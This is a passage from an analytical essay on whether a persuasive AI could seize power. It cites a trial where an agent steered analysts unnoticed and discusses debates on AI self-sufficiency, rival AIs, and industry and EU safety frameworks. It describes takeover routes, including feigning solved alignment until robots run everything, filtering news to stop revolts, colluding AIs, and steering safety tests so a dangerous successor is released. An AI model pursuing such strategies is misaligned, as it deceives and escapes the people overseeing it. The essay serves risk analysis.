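Most persuasion experiments measure how far people move on a scale, but how much a few points affect a decision depends on how close it already is. Suppose nine officials vote independently on a proposal that needs a majority, and each has an even chance of voting yes. An AI that raises each official's chance to 60 percent raises the proposal's chance of passing from 50 to 73 percent. Now suppose the proposal is to give the AI command of the army, and each official has only a 5 percent chance of voting yes. If the AI again adds 10 points to each official's chance, the proposal has only a 0.6 percent chance of passing. A moderately persuasive AI could therefore decide many close questions but have almost no chance of getting people to do something drastic.

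The best evidence on close questions comes from a trial that Anthropic published in October. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by having 50 professional analysts work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. The analysts estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

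Along the way they faced four choices that competent analysts could make either way. One was whether to measure a farm's success by its crop per hectare or its crop per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

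A coin flip set the agent's option for each choice, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50 percent. If each choice was independent, about 55 percent of the analysts would have chosen the agent's option all four times. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent argued against them.

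The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61 percent of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it is a measured case of several harmless-looking decisions together settling a larger one, which the argument about the trusted adviser lacked.

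Most of the analysts didn't notice the agent's influence. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although 77 percent repeated its arguments, some nearly word for word. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Experts were misjudging what influenced them long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

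These results don't show that a minister has an 86 percent chance of doing what an AI suggests. The analysts knew their methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. They also didn't risk losing a job or going to prison over crop per hectare. In 39 percent of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so many may have gone along with the agent because they had no view of their own. A general would have strong views about an AI's request to move troops, and the general's colleagues would have views too.

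The trial is more worrying for decisions that look technical but determine who has power. Herdagdelen and colleagues mention AI safety research. Someone testing a new model has to choose which behaviours to measure, which comparison is fair and how many failures are too many, and increasingly makes these choices with an AI's help. An AI trying to get a dangerous successor released could recommend a defensible test that the successor would pass, without ever asking for the release.

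Such an AI might not need a plan to gain this kind of control. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side still picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If a thousand analysts use the same model, they may all make the same choice, which then looks like a consensus among experts. Analysts working without the model would make different mistakes, and some of them would notice the others'.

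### Keeping people persuaded

An AI that ruled by persuasion would still need people to run power stations, dig mines and make computer chips. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade anyone but couldn't run civilisation without humans. Another reader replied that it would convince everyone that the problem of aligning AI was solved, get them to deploy robots that could run everything, and only then take over. This reader added that people would probably deploy such robots if alignment really had been solved, too.

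This is a good but unpleasant answer, because the preparations would look like ordinary economic progress. People already want robots that do dull and dangerous work, so the AI would mainly have to keep people from worrying about it.

The AI would have to keep this up until the robots were ready, so how long that takes matters a great deal. Suppose people have a 5 percent chance each year of seeing through the AI and regaining control. Its influence would then have a 60 percent chance of lasting 10 years, but only an 8 percent chance of lasting 50.

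Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could sustain itself without humans. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its own power grid, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and chips, and build the robots that do all this. In their *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says that AI will more likely than not reach this point within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

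Lee's main reason is that physical machines take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier he had visited a company whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots are much harder to make because they need hands nearly as good as a person's and have to work for years without constant repairs. Even after someone builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones into use.

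He also thinks a lot of necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and AI is improving the brains quickly. She expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers because automating that work would be profitable, and she expects more intelligent systems to work out the rest by trial and error. She also doesn't rule out that AI could skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, somewhat like bacteria.

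Lee has better evidence than Cotra about how slowly hardware has spread so far. But human engineers did the design work in his examples, and Cotra's forecast assumes that far more capable AI will do much of it. People disagree just as widely about when such AI will arrive. In a November debate described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, whereas the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

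An AI could also get by without people even if its robots were not very good. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) separates three stages in automating an industry. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep producing without people. At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. A company would keep its human workers well past adequacy because they would still be useful. But an AI aiming to get rid of humans could do so at adequacy if it accepted a much poorer economy for a while.

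Until an AI can run without people, the number it needs may matter more than whether it needs any. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 necessary workers turns to sabotage each year. An AI that depends on 10 million workers would face 10,000 saboteurs a year, but one that depends on 1,000 would face one. Cotra points out that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a few willing defectors or coerced people could be enough for a takeover.

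Lee doubts that it will fall so low for a long time, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered all over the world. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99 percent of the work, someone still has to be in Chile to do the rest. But he accepts that an AI could run a society much sooner if it could direct people's bodies. They would wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it told them. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people. It would take tens of millions of workers, though, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

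If an AI had only ordinary powers of persuasion, it would be reasonable to hope that people would not put up with its control. That hope is much less reassuring if the AI is a superhuman persuader, because it would be good at getting people to accept such control. Even without that kind of persuasion, warehouse workers already follow instructions from a headset because they are paid to.

People might also be unable to control an AI that depended on them. Every dictator has needed farmers and soldiers, yet many have died peacefully in office, because subjects who all want to revolt may each be afraid to go first. An AI that filtered people's news could keep them from finding out how many others agreed with them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

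An AI might therefore be able to rule people while it still depended on their labour, but it could not kill everyone and survive until it no longer needed them. As long as it depended on millions of people, it could lose their cooperation. If Lee is right, they would have decades to notice what was happening and stop working.

### Whether rival AIs would help

The world is unlikely to contain only one persuasive AI. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thought that if AI gave everyone similar powers of persuasion, more people would compete for power and it would end up more evenly spread. The same reader noted that the few people with access to the most expensive machines might instead use them to dominate everyone else. The outcome depends largely on how far the best system is ahead of the second best. A rival system a few months behind may be able to recognise a manipulative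 argument even if it couldn't have invented it.

Another AI would also have to be willing to expose the manipulation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* treats collusion as a real possibility, even between AIs with different goals. For example, two systems might both benefit if people stopped checking what AI told them. But an AI that exposed a rival's lie could gain the trust that the rival lost. Nobody knows which incentive would be stronger, because these systems don't exist yet.

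People can affect whether an AI's influence becomes permanent control. The essay suggests giving different AIs conflicting goals, placing them where they can check each other, and offering an AI a reward for reporting its own lies. It also advises governments not to give all the copies of one AI a large shared memory, because that would make it easier for copies advising different officials to coordinate a story.

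Rival AIs that are too alike protect people much less than their number suggests. Suppose that three AIs review a minister's briefing, and each has an even chance of exposing a lie in it. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the lie is about 88 percent. If all three are versions of the same model and always fail together, the chance is only 50 percent. A government that bought its AI adviser and the AIs that inspect it from the same company might be closer to the second case.

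The minister must then decide whom to believe. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, someone who watches two trusted AIs accuse each other might conclude that one is lying, but might also stop trusting both, side with their favourite, or dismiss the matter as the kind of mistake AIs sometimes make. The essay's warning that distrustful people will lose out to faster rivals is only partly true. Double-checking everything makes a bank slower than its competitors, but it can also stop the bank from acting on a lie that would put it out of business.

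Some experimental evidence suggests that arguments between AIs help people find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who answered without any help. AI judges also answered more accurately when the debaters became more persuasive, presumably because it is easier to argue well for something true.

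These judges had advantages that a minister would lack. Each question had a right answer in a text, software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were real, and the judges had no history with either debater. A minister asking whether an old friend is disloyal may have no text to check and may have relied on one of the AIs for years.

In the Anthropic trial, the agent influenced the analysts without deceiving them, by arguing for only one side and rarely explaining why a competent person might choose the other. KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's own view first. This defence would be easier to set up, and it should work well against an AI with an accidental bias. It would work less well against an AI with a hidden aim, which could give a deliberately weak argument for the other side.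 A second, independent AI would be much better in that case.

Rival AIs are therefore a real defence, but people have to build that defence deliberately, because having several AI companies doesn't ensure that a person who needs a second opinion gets one.

### What developers and governments do about it

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation is among the gravest dangers of their products. Google DeepMind considers it one. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation. The company was concerned about models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting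 shutdown*, 2025).

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) still called this level "exploratory" in March. Version 3.1 of the framework followed in April, and Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest version in July. It keeps manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels, which trigger precautions before a risk becomes severe. The weapons domain and the combined domain have these levels, but manipulation does not.

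Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a more important gap for anyone worried about takeover. It classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning that the danger comes from a person who uses the model to manipulate others. If a model reaches the critical level, the company must show that its precautions make the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model to the public, but not before its own staff use it. Yet a manipulative AI might gain the most by influencing the company's leaders and researchers. The misalignment domain does cover some risky uses inside the company, but it focuses mainly on stealth and a model's awareness of its own situation. A charming, trusted assistant might not be flagged for either.

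Google DeepMind may also consider what other companies have released. If similar models are already available with few safeguards, one more adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for each decision, but if every company followed it, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

Outsiders can't easily check how the company applies these rules. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the lack of outside accountability. The company promises to involve external experts "as needed", but doesn't say when that would be, who can block a release, or what happens when its own teams disagree.

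OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its list of main risks in April 2025. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four such risks. The highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company said that the framework was for severe harms that met specific criteria, and that persuasion did not meet them. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

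OpenAI's criteria help to explain the decision. The company defined a severe harm as one on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it wanted to track risks whose harms would be sudden or impossible to undo. A misleading election advert doesn't fit that description, and the weak results of AI campaigning in 2026 support the company's judgement about adverts. But that judgement is a poor reason to ignore persuasion as a means to something worse. If an AI gained control of a country through persuasion, the irreversible harm would be the loss of control, and a list of final harms could easily include that loss but leave out the persuasion that led to it.

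Anthropic took a third position in the 2024 version of its safety policy. It acknowledged that very persuasive models could be dangerous but said nobody yet understood the capability well enough for the company to make commitments about it. This was more candid than claiming the risk was small, but it meant the policy gave less protection against persuasion than against dangers that are easier to measure.

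European rules reduce the practical importance of these differences. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own list of risks a few months earlier, but by signing it took on a duty to assess manipulation in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published separate frameworks for meeting their legal obligations in Europe and California, according to the GovAI review.

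The code's definition is also better suited to the takeover argument, because it covers manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. Testing only mass propaganda would leave out the decision-makers. Developers have no established way to test manipulation of this group, since the existing experiments use paid volunteers instead of officials. Google DeepMind plans to study more deeply held beliefs next, as well as the effects of audio, video and AI agents.

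Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

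These bans give companies a good reason not to build products that exploit people. They would be less effective against the kind of influence seen in the Anthropic trial. The agent in that trial told the truth, made reasonable arguments and caused no obvious harm, so it would be hard to call its technique deceptive. An adviser could steer a government in the same way for years. A court would also have to learn about the manipulation before it could act, which is difficult when the victims believe they made up their own minds.

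The *International AI Safety Report*, which advises governments but doesn't bind them, is more cautious than the EU code about how serious the problem is now. Bengio and colleagues discuss influence and manipulation mainly as a kind of malicious use, which they judged to be documented but not yet widespread, and which might grow as models improved. They treat loss of control as a separate risk, although the case for a takeover by persuasion involves both.

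The EU code and Google rank manipulation among the top four risks, OpenAI removed it from its top list, and the scientific review includes it without treating it as especially alarming. They may disagree less than it seems about how persuasive AI is, because they sort risks for different purposes. None of the four has shown that it could detect an AI that is almost always right but misleads one important person once.

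All of these safeguards also depend on people who can be persuaded. They choose the tests, decide whether the evidence of safety is convincing, and approve the release. If they do this work with the model's help, the model can influence the checks on its own safety.

### Multiplying the conditions

A single probability of catastrophe would depend heavily on the chance assigned to each requirement. Suppose that catastrophe requires somebody to build a superhuman persuader with harmful aims, as well as the four conditions above: influence over decisions that matter, independence from human labour, no effective opposition, and safeguards that fail. Suppose also that these five requirements are independent. If each has a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is about 3 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the result is about 59 percent.

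The arithmetic is right, but the conditions are not independent. A persuader good enough to win over ministers would also be better at getting its robots built, discrediting its rivals and reassuring its inspectors. Very fast progress in AI would both bring the robots sooner and leave regulators less time.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the bad one, each of the five conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding, and in the good one, each has a 10 percent chance. We don't know which future we are in, so each condition has a 50 percent chance overall. The chance that all five hold together is about 30 percent, nearly all of it from the bad future. Multiplying the five 50 percent estimates, as if the conditions were independent, would give only about 3 percent.

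We can avoid this mistake by judging each condition as if the earlier ones had already come true. In the model, if the first condition holds, we are probably in the bad future, so the chance of the second rises from 50 to 82 percent. If the second also holds, the chance of the third rises to 89 percent. People find this hard. When they consider whether rival AIs would expose a lie, they tend to picture today's chatbots and politicians instead of a world in which a superhuman persuader has already captured a government and is building robots.

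Dependence between the stages can also make a catastrophe less likely, because success at one stage could cause failure at the next. For example, an AI that visibly manipulated a president would frighten other governments into cracking down. The sceptics who expect people to adapt are in effect predicting this, but people can react this way only if they notice the early successes.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions also gives the chance of only one route to catastrophe. If there were three independent routes, each with a 3 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9 percent. Some routes also need fewer conditions. An AI that could rule while still depending on human workers wouldn't need the second condition, and removing its 50 percent chance from the calculation doubles the result from 3 to 6 percent. Some of the ways manipulation could ruin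 the future without a takeover also need fewer conditions.

Adding up the probabilities of different routes to permanent control can overstate the danger, because the routes overlap. Gaining control of a chief executive, a minister or a whole electorate might all require the same safety tests to fail. If those tests have a 50 percent chance of catching the AI before it starts, the combined probability of these routes cannot exceed 50 percent, however many there are.

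Dependence between the conditions also affects which precautions are worth taking. In the example of the two futures, a government might set up one safeguard that works equally well in both, perhaps by having inspectors work without the AI's advice. The safeguard would still fail half the time, but the chance of catastrophe would drop from 30 to 16 percent because the safeguard would no longer tend to fail in the same future as everything else.
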